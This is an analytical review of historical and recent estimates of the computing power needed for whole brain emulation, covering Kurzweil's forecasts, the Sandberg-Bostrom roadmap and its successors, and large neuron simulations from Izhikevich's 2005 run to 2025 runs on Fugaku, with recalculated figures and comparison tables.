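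Kurzweil's main answer to the question of software was that engineers could copy the brain's design. They would begin by slicing and scanning frozen brains, and by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan living ones from the inside. He also argued that software was improving as quickly as hardware. His best example came from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, who studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But people already knew how to state this problem precisely and solve it, so the example tells us little about how long it takes to find a program for abilities that nobody can specify.

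Developers instead got much of their software by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first working out how the brain does the same tasks. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that researchers largely ignored such networks until the mid-2010s, when computing became cheap enough to train networks with many layers. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network, had told him in 1964 that more layers should help, but Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea. This history supports Kurzweil's belief that hardware was holding software back.

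Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, which also weakens Kurzweil's use of the $1,000 computer. Carlsmith's example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played about five million games against itself during training. A forecast of when $1,000 will buy enough computing power to run a brain-like program does not show when anyone will be able to create one.

### Usable speed

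Kurzweil's price data use rated speed, which programs seldom reach because memory and data transfer often limit them first. The blogger made a related complaint, that a "calculation" is "a pretty slippery item". On early machines, one instruction might take a single clock cycle and another six, and storing the result in memory might take a further instruction.

In his reply, Kurzweil addressed how much memory the brain needs but not how fast data reach the processor. In 2012 he put the memory at about 20 billion bytes, which personal computers could already provide and an RTX 4090 can hold. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, that is one byte for every 5,000, so it is enough only if a program can store the brain's patterns without recording each connection.

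### Fitting a curve

Kurzweil agreed with critics that an exponential trend in any one technology must end when it runs out of resources, and in 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over each time. Electromechanical machines gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

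Prices have partly followed Kurzweil's predictions. The blogger fitted a straight line to the 2024 chart, which has a logarithmic vertical scale, and found about 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18 months. This is exponential growth, but not the double exponential growth Kurzweil described in 2001 and 2005, which would curve upwards on such a chart. He now describes the trend as roughly a straight line.

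Kurzweil's theory could not determine in advance which curve to expect, because small changes in its assumptions produce very different futures, as the 2005 appendix shows. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, for example, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected that version because matter and energy seem to be finite, and chose the double exponential because it matched the data so far. His forecast therefore depends on that fit, and later prices did not follow the curve.

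### The complexity of neurons

If neurons compute in more ways than by sending impulses, the brain estimate itself could be too low. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) argued that proteins and local voltages inside a neuron process a great deal of information even when the neuron does not fire. He thought that such biological details raise the computing requirement by several orders of magnitude.

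In 2001 Kurzweil argued that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has little to do with thinking. That is plausible, but nobody had measured how much of the complexity could be left out. In his 2024 book he added that if 10¹⁴ calculations per second proved too few, computers would "soon" be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, a requirement 1,000 times higher would take 13 more years to meet, and one 100,000 times higher would take 22.

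## The 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap and its successors

In 2005 Kurzweil gave one figure for reproducing the brain's functions and a higher one for copying a particular person's mind. Sandberg and Bostrom took this idea further in their 2008 roadmap, describing eleven levels of detail at which someone might simulate a brain and estimating the computing power for eight of them, from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Nobody knew which level an emulation would need, so they did not choose a single figure. They argued that most of the uncertainty about computing power came from not knowing which biological details matter, and that experiments could in principle reduce it.

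### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the levels from a hierarchy that John Fiala introduced at the Oxford workshop in May 2007. Level 1 represents the brain as a set of mental modules, like a traditional AI program. Level 2 represents its regions and the connections between them. Level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4, the spiking network, includes every neuron and the impulses it sends. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into small pieces called compartments and follows the voltage, currents and ion channels in each one. Levels 6 to 9 add the cell's chemistry, then its proteins and their positions. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum effects.

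The computing power needed rises steeply from level 1 to level 11, but the amount of theory needed falls. Emulating a brain at level 1 would require knowing what each part of it computes, while level 10 would require little more than basic mechanics and the position of every molecule.

An emulation that leaves out the smallest parts can work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events at some level do not depend on the details below it. Computers have this property, so a program that emulates an old computer has to reproduce only its stored bits and the operations on them, not the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, because tiny movements grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level. They also cited an experiment in which stimulating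 individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small disturbances in a brain can sometimes have large effects.

### The processing table

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of items to update by the FLOPs per item and the number of updates per second. These are five of their eight estimates, with the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough computing power.

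| Level | Items × FLOPs per item × updates per second | Printed FLOP/s | Year, commodity computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10¹³ connections × 1 × 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
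| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules × 10³ × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

At level 3, the brain has 100 million populations of neurons joined by 10¹³ connections. Updating each connection takes one FLOP, and the program does this 100 times a second:

10¹³ × 1 × 10² = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

At level 4, the program updates 10¹⁵ connections every millisecond, using ten FLOPs for each:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

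The printed figure is 10¹⁸, ten times less. It would be correct for 10¹⁴ connections, which is within the current range for the human brain, but the roadmap's estimate of storage at this level also uses 10¹⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain the difference, so it is probably a slip.

The electrophysiology estimate is ambiguous too. The roadmap allows 10³ FLOPs "per ms per compartment" and also lists 10⁴ updates a second. The printed total of 10²² assumes 10³ FLOPs per update, but the wording implies 10³ FLOPs per millisecond, which gives 10²¹. Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs "quite debatable" and did not think exact numbers were necessary, since a tenfold increase in the computing required would add only about five years to the wait for sufficient hardware.

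Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the memory needed to hold the state of the brain, at 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network (level 4) and 10,000 for electrophysiology (level 5). Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing by 10,000 but increases the memory by only 25%. They concluded that processing would be the harder requirement to meet.

An emulated brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. That would add little to a requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s but a substantial amount to the 10¹⁵ needed at level 3.

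### The workshop poll

To narrow the range, Sandberg and Bostrom reported an informal poll of workshop participants. The consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, although later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that capturing the differences between individual brains would take at least level 4. He expected that computation by ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and random variation at synapses would probably require level 6 or lower.

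The roadmap lists thirteen participants besides Sandberg and Bostrom, including specialists in brain scanning and neural modelling, Hanson, the philosopher Toby Ord, and three people who had made earlier estimates (Merkle, Freitas and Leitl). Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish the poll question's wording or the number of votes. People who accept an invitation to plan a brain emulation are probably more likely than others to think that it needs only a manageable level of detail. The poll therefore reflects the views of a small, sympathetic group, and even their expectations ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

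Early emulations may also need more detail than later ones, because researchers may have to build a detailed version before they learn what to leave out. Bostrom made the same argument in 1998 about the first human-level AI.

### Checking the dates

The two columns of dates come from different price trends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the computing power a dollar bought in commodity machines rose tenfold about every 6.4 years, while the fastest supercomputers improved tenfold every 3.7 years. Extending these trends gave dates of 2042 and 2019, respectively, for a spiking network.

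The 2019 date is wrong for a $1 million computer. The supercomputer trend starts from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost roughly $100 million. At a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, computing power per dollar grows about 940-fold in eleven years, so $1 million would buy about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2019, and 10¹⁸ would still cost about $100 million. The other supercomputer dates also fit a budget of about $100 million. For $1 million, they should all be about seven years later, which moves the spiking network to 2026.

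Actual prices agree with the formula, not the table. In 2020, $1 million bought 100 V100 chips, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of the printed requirement and a thousandth of the 10¹⁹ that the table's own inputs give. Supercomputers were also a little late. In 2022, Frontier, an American machine that cost about $600 million, became the first to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test.

By 2025 hardware prices lay between the two trends. At the RTX 5090's launch price, $1 million bought 500 cards with a combined peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The commodity formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for that year and the supercomputer formula 4 × 10¹⁷. The cards fell short of 10¹⁸ by a factor of 20. Depending on which trend prices followed from there, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2030 to 2033 and 10¹⁹ by about 2034 to 2040. These dates are optimistic, because they count only the price of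 the cards and assume that a simulation can run them at peak speed.

The roadmap concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. On the commodity trend, $1 million would not buy the required 10²² FLOP/s until 2068, so emulation before mid-century would require either a machine on the supercomputer trend or a much larger budget. A budget of $1 billion would buy that much computing power in about 2049 on the commodity trend.

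### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The roadmap's dates only show when computers would be fast enough. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other things an emulation needs: a project that can pay for the computer, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (100,000 in Sandberg's case).

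In each run he chose:

- a level of detail, usually within one level of detailed electrophysiology, following the workshop's consensus
- a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- an S-shaped curve for the growth of computing power, fitted to historical data and levelling off at some physical limit
- a starting date for serious research within the next 30 years, with about ten years to develop scanning and a much less certain time for the neuroscience

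In each run, an emulation arrived once the requirements for computing power, neuroscience and scanning had all been met. The median date was 2064, excluding the fifth of all runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Half of the successful runs fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% succeeded before 2040. Computing power was the last requirement met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

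The result depends heavily on the assumed growth of computing power. With a different set of historical data the median moved only to 2059, but in 51% of runs hardware never became good enough. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with an exponential, which has no upper limit, the median moved to 2115. The exponential followed the slow average growth of the whole historical record, whereas the S-shaped curve could follow the faster growth of recent years before levelling off.

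His units may also have affected the dates. He wrote that emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he described as roughly the level of proteins. But 10²⁷ MIPS is 10³³ instructions per second, and the roadmap's estimate for simulating proteins is 10²⁶ FLOP/s. His description fits only if the 10²⁷ figure is in operations per second. If the model compared requirements in FLOP/s with hardware in MIPS, it overstated the computing power needed by a factor of about a million, and its hardware dates are probably decades too late.

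What happens afterwards also depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing power, a project can barely afford one emulation, and researchers will have had years of warning from simulations of smaller animals. If it is neuroscience, computers may already be fast enough to run many emulations as soon as the first one works. In some of Sandberg's runs, $1 million would pay for billions of them. He warned that the model was "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", and that those distributions were his own guesses.

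### What changed by 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues set out in 2025 to update the roadmap, with much better evidence on how researchers record, map and simulate brains.

The roadmap assigned one FLOP count to each level of detail, but Zanichelli and colleagues show that the computation needed to simulate a neuron also depends on how accurate the simulation has to be. They report that the simplest spiking model takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond. A more flexible model published by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 10 to 40 with coarse time steps and hundreds or thousands with smaller ones. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. At high accuracy, a simple model can need as much computation as a detailed one.

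They also doubted that neurons need as many compartments as the roadmap assumed. Its 10¹⁵ compartments amount to about 10,000 for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some models use thousands, but that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations. This greatly reduces the estimate for electrophysiology. In one of the project's scenarios, each of 86 billion neurons has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and the program updates everything 10,000 times a second:

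- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total. The total is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's 10²², but it is close to the 10¹⁹ that the roadmap's inputs give for a spiking network, because both of those calculations mostly consist of updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses thousands of times a second.

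Most of that work is avoidable. Between impulses, the synapses in this scenario change in a simple, predictable way, so a program can calculate the whole change when the next impulse arrives, using roughly 100 FLOPs. If each synapse receives one impulse per second, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷, nearly all of it for the neurons. Real programs would save less, because impulses arrive irregularly and the computer must fetch data from scattered parts of memory. Even the lower total is about 300 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching the brain's performance.

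Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to emulate a brain molecule by molecule. Molecular simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while ion channels and other working parts of a neuron often take milliseconds or longer to act. They think such simulations will be useful mainly for setting the parameters of simpler models.

### From processing speed to memory and data

In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 project, estimates that even with the simplest neuron models, simulating a human brain in real time needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and 20,000 graphics processors. His estimate of one to ten million operations a second for a simple neuron implies a lower total, roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for 86 billion neurons. He doesn't explain the gap, but the computation needed for synapses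 could account for it.

The number of processors seems to depend more on memory than on speed. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so 20,000 of them hold 1,600 terabytes, within his range. Each chip's general-purpose circuits perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for all 20,000, an eighth of what he says the simulation needs. The chips also have much faster circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers, but simulations of neurons can seldom use them.

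Schons says that the processors would spend most of their time moving data and would run slower than real time. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this. They found that the amount of memory a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, while the time to read from it had improved tenfold only every 19 years. They warned that updating everything in memory would take longer and longer, and that emulations might have to run on many processors, each with its own small memory.

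In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. Schons thinks the main obstacle is getting enough data to set the models' parameters. His best evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has built a satisfactory emulation of the worm. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, because the worm bends and twists too much for microscopes to follow every cell.

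Collecting the data for a human brain would be far more expensive. Schons estimates that the first map of its wiring would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. No existing method can record every neuron in a large living brain individually, so researchers would also have to infer much of the neurons' behaviour from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, which nobody has shown to work at scale.

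He guesses that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. His optimistic date is close to the roadmap's "before mid-century", but he bases it on the pace of laboratory work, so faster computers would do little to bring it forward. He also expects AI to help less than many people hope, because chemistry and physics limit how quickly brain tissue can be prepared and imaged.

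Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would behave like a typical person but have no particular person's memories. That would meet the roadmap's standard for a "species generic" emulation but not the next standard, which requires emulating an individual. The project's computing scenarios describe an even more limited emulation, because they leave out long-term changes in synapses, although Schons lists changes in the brain's wiring caused by its own activity among the essential parts of an emulation. A brain simulated that way could respond to what it saw and heard but could not form lasting memories.

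## Brain simulations on supercomputers and neuromorphic machines, 2005–2026

The roadmap's figures were calculated for programs that nobody had written. Since 2005, several groups have run networks of model neurons as large as a mammal's cortex, and a few have used as many neurons as the human brain has. These runs show how much computing power a particular simulation needs on a real computer, but only once its slow speed is taken into account. They do not show that a computer can match a brain, as their builders have usually acknowledged.

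### Izhikevich's human-sized network

On 27 October 2005 Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. In a statement reproduced in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, he said the network represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in electrical recordings from living brains.

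The simulation took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors to model one second of brain activity, a slowdown factor of about 4.3 million.

Izhikevich saved computing power by using a formula of his own that reproduces the timing of a neuron's impulses without modelling the ion channels that cause them. He also avoided storing 10¹⁵ connections, which would have filled thousands of terabytes, by having the program regenerate random connections whenever it needed them. The synapses therefore could not grow stronger or weaker with experience. Acamedia's *Large brain simulations*, a copy of a page from his institute, confirms that the human-sized version had no such plasticity.

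The processors ran at three billion clock cycles a second, so the whole run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ cycles, or 350 for each synapse. A computer would have to run that total every second to simulate the same network in real time. This is low for a network of that size because the model was so simple.

Izhikevich's much smaller published follow-up, *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008), simulated only a million neurons, but based their long-distance wiring on a scan of a human brain and their local wiring on microscope studies of cat visual cortex.

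### How to misread a slowdown factor

In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm simulated a much smaller network in more detail, with 22 million neurons, each divided into six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. The neurons were spaced as if spread over 16 square centimetres of cortex. A KTH thesis on the same line of work, *Large-scale simulation of neuronal systems*, compares a network of 8 million neurons to the cortex of a small mammal.

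Sandberg and Bostrom list Djurfeldt's run in an appendix to the roadmap, with "computing requirements" of 11.5 TFLOPS, or 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. It is tempting to divide this by the number of synapses:

1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ synapses ≈ 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse.

For a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The answer looks convincing, partly because the roadmap prints the same figure for a spiking network. But it is wrong, because Djurfeldt's computer needed 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Running the network in real time would have taken 5,942 times as much computing power:

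1,045 × 5,942 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per synapse,

which gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹⁵ synapses. A computer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could run the human-sized version, but it would need an hour and 39 minutes for each second of brain activity.

The corrected figure is still rough. The roadmap doesn't say whether 11.5 TFLOPS was the computer's rated speed or the speed the program reached. If it was the rated speed, the program did fewer FLOPs than the calculation assumes, perhaps several times fewer. The estimate also depends on whether it is scaled up by synapses or by neurons. Djurfeldt's network had only 500 synapses per neuron, so simulating the neurons themselves may have taken much of the computation. Simulating each neuron in real time would take about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and 86 billion of them would need 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A network with as many neurons and synapses as the human brain would need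 between 2.7 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Bostrom got his 2005 figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by scaling up from the Blue Brain project's computer. That figure, too, is right only if the simulation ran in real time, and the roadmap's entry for Blue Brain gives no slowdown factor.

### IBM's cat-scale network and the dispute with Markram

IBM's simulations were part of SyNAPSE, a programme for brain-like electronics funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, wanted to design a new kind of chip and used simulations to explore what it should do. Modha (2009) listed the earlier simulations in *Archives for 2009*. In 2006 and 2007 the team ran one network with as many neurons as 40% of a mouse's cortex and another with as many as a rat's cortex, both ten times slower than real time. In early 2009 it ran one 1% the size of the human cortex.

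That November the team announced a network larger than a cat's cortex. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. They used point neurons, which treat each cell as a single point with one voltage, but their synapses could learn. IBM gave several figures for how much slower than real time the simulations ran, from 83 to 1,000 times. The figures varied partly because the computer had to deliver every impulse, so more active neurons took longer to simulate. When its neurons fired once a second on average, the 1.6-billion-neuron network took 643 seconds to simulate one second.

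Modha also predicted that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time by 2019, on a supercomputer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (one exaflop) and four petabytes of memory. He did not print the sum, but his figures give it. The team had simulated 4.5% of a human cortex at 1/83 of real time on a machine with 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

5 × 10¹⁴ × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This calculation includes the slowdown but uses IBM's most favourable figure. A slowdown of 643 would raise the answer to 7 × 10¹⁸. The calculation also assumes a human cortex with about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, a fifth of the 10¹⁵ that other authors often use for the brain. The hardware arrived late, with Frontier in 2022.

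Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led Blue Brain at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt", according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. He objected mainly to the point neurons, which had no branches or detailed ion channels and in his view left out 99.999% of the brain, according to Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). He also thought the computing was trivial. In a copy of the letter that jbenet (2012) posted online, Markram wrote that his own group had run tens of millions of such neurons as a test four years earlier, and that most existing simulators, including NEST, could do what IBM had done.

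Markram was right that the neurons were simple, but Modha had not claimed otherwise. Before the announcement Modha had said that the network was not as powerful as a cat's brain "in terms of function", and he noted on his web page that it "does not chase the rat". IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that he kept correcting journalists who wrote "cat brain" when he had said "cat-scale". The term was still bound to mislead, since most readers would think "cat-scale simulation" meant a simulation of a cat's brain.

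Markram's claim that the computing was trivial is harder to defend. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a rival SyNAPSE team, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors and was impressed that IBM had divided the work among them with only 0.3% variation. The developers of the NEST simulator reached a similar size only in 2013, on a much faster computer, which supports his doubt.

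The Scientific American essay on the dispute, *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, placed the two projects at opposite extremes of simplicity and realism. Neither simulation had senses, control of a body, or structures such as the cerebellum. Their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a waking cat's brain activity. The essay suggested comparing the two models directly to find out how much brain function is lost by using simple neurons. That would have been a better test than either side's arguments, but it would have required models that could perform some function.

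### Blue Brain's ten years

In *The Blue Brain Project*, Markram (2006) argued that IBM's Blue Gene computers allowed a great leap in the detail a brain model could include. In 2009 he said that building a human brain was not impossible and "we can do it in 10 years".

Six years later Blue Brain published a reconstruction of a third of a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex. Hebrew University's *Towards a digital brain* gives its size as about 30,000 cells and 36 million synapses. Each cell had about 500 compartments, and each compartment needed more than ten differential equations, so the computer had to solve over 100 million equations at every time step. Each cell needed more than 2,000 times as many equations as Izhikevich's formula, which uses two for a whole neuron.

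The reconstruction contained about one three-millionth as many neurons as a human brain, so Markram's date was far too early. Limited computing power was only part of the reason, because his method also required measurements of the shape, ion channels and connections of many kinds of cell. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to start, is often confused with Blue Brain, but Destexhe (2021) stressed in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that the two were very different in scope.

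### The K computer and the memory limit

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used NEST to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer, then the world's fourth-fastest. According to Gizmodo, simulating one second of activity took 82,944 processors about 40 minutes, which is about 2,400 times slower than real time. The program stored 24 bytes for each synapse and used about a petabyte of memory. It connected the neurons at random because the team was not trying to reproduce a real brain. The purpose was to test the limits of the software and the computer, according to *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation* in Medical Design Briefs.

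Memory limited the network's size. Every time a neuron fired, each processor had to check whether it held any of the neurons that should receive the impulse. R&D World quotes Markus Diesmann, one of NEST's developers, as saying that an efficient check takes one bit on each processor for every neuron in the network. For a billion neurons, that is 125 megabytes on each processor before it stores any synapses. At the scale of a human brain, each processor would need 100 times the memory that supercomputers had per processor. KTH, whose researchers worked with Diesmann, traced the problem to the way the program built the network. It did not establish at the start which processors needed which signals, so it had to send every signal to all of them. With the team's new method, processors exchange that information while they build the network.

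Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013) put the network at 1% of the brain's and the K computer's measured speed at 1.05 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Diesmann's group argued at the time that if K could hold 1% of the brain's network, an exaflop computer, about 100 times faster, should be able to hold all of it. IBM's exaflop computer was supposed to run the network in nearly real time, but a computer 100 times larger than K would still need at least 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. Running the whole network in real time at K's efficiency would require 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. "Brain simulation at exascale" can therefore mean either holding the network or running it in real time, and the two requirements differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

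The table shows the same correction for four runs, using each computer's rated or measured speed.

| Run | Computer's FLOP/s | FLOP/s per synapse, ignoring slowdown | FLOP/s per synapse, in real time | Real-time total for 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djurfeldt, 2006 | 1.15 × 10¹³ | 1,045 | 6.2 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| IBM cat-scale, 2009, slowdown of 83 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 56 | 4,700 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
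| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 120 | 1.8 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 1,010 | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Ignoring the slowdown, Djurfeldt's run and the K run both used about 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, although K was 900 times faster and simulated much simpler neurons. Teams usually add synapses until the memory is full, as Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did, so this ratio mostly measures how much processing speed a supercomputer has for each byte of memory, and isn't evidence of how much a synapse needs.

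The corrected figures differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The most detailed neurons do not explain the spread, since K's simple neurons took about 500 times as much computing power as IBM's. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the time steps, the firing rates and the time processors spent waiting for data. These totals are therefore better read as the computing power particular programs used than as estimates of the brain's.

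### Neuromorphic machines

A neuromorphic chip copies some of the brain's organisation in hardware. It keeps memory next to the circuits that use it and does most of its work only when an impulse arrives. Supercomputers use much of their time and energy moving data, so this design can make simulations faster and more energy-efficient.

Before building its TrueNorth chip, IBM's team simulated it with a program called Compass. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) used the program to run 65 billion model neurons and 16 trillion synapses on a Blue Gene computer, 388 times slower than real time. To save memory, they reduced each synapse to a single bit, so a connection was either present or absent. Each neuron had only 256 synapses, compared with about 10,000 in their figures for the brain, so although the network had three times as many neurons as their figure for the human cortex, it had only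 8% as many synapses.

Later that year the team ran a larger version on the supercomputer Sequoia. Modha (2012), in *1014*, reported 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain has, and 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses, running 1,542 times slower than real time. The title refers to DARPA's target of 10¹⁴ synapses. Modha added that the team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. Preissl and colleagues, who wanted to find out what TrueNorth could do, also wrote that modelling the brain was not their goal.

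SpiNNaker, a computer designed by Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester, uses many small, low-power processors that send one another short messages, much as neurons send impulses. Sharp, Petersen and Furber, in *Real-Time Million-Synapse Simulation of Rat Barrel Cortex*, used prototypes with a thousand processors to simulate, in real time, 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the part of a rodent's brain that handles its whiskers. The full machine, which Manchester switched on in 2018, has a million processor cores. Furber's group designed it to simulate up to a billion neurons, about 1% of those in a human brain, in real time.

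The makers of neuromorphic machines often measure speed in synaptic operations per second. In December 2023 Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, which it expected to perform 228 trillion a second, and compared this with the estimated rate of the human brain. The comparison is reasonable, since 2.28 × 10¹⁴ falls within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, but networks with similar rates can differ greatly in size. The 16 trillion synapses in the Compass run received an average of 8.1 impulses a second, or at most 1.3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations for each simulated second. A human brain with six times as many synapses, each receiving about one impulse a second, would perform about 10¹⁴ a second.

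The operations also differ. An operation in Compass adds a fixed amount to a neuron's voltage if a bit is set, and nobody knows how many such additions would match what a biological synapse does with one impulse.

### Runs at human size

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real time, which would have taken about ten hours. The simulation had 50 times as many neurons as the K run and was 20 times faster relative to real time. But its neurons averaged only 600 synapses each, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, for a total of about 5 × 10¹³ synapses.

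The team based the wiring on an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan could show thick bundles of fibres but was far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the connections the program made between neurons were guesses. Such a model can have roughly the right amount of signalling between regions even if almost every connection is wrong.

Neuron counts can also be misleading because neurons differ so much. A team used the K computer to simulate a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, most of the number in a human brain. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, according to the abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, while a large cell in the cortex can have thousands. Having so few inputs per neuron let K simulate 40 times as many neurons as it had in 2013.

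Other groups have used the extra computing power to simulate neurons in more detail. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers reported simulating a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, K's successor, with about 9 million many-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. If it used all of Fugaku's 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, simulating 86 billion neurons the same way in real time would take about 10²³ FLOP/s, ten times the roadmap's estimate for electrophysiology. Diesmann's group was instead preparing to run about 20 billion simpler point neurons, as many as in a human cortex, on the German supercomputer JUPITER.

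| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10¹¹ | almost 10¹⁵ | Point | 4.3 million |
| Djurfeldt, 2006 | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 6 compartments | 5,942 |
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 8.9 × 10¹² | Point | 83 to 1,000 |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Point, one-bit synapses | 1,542 |
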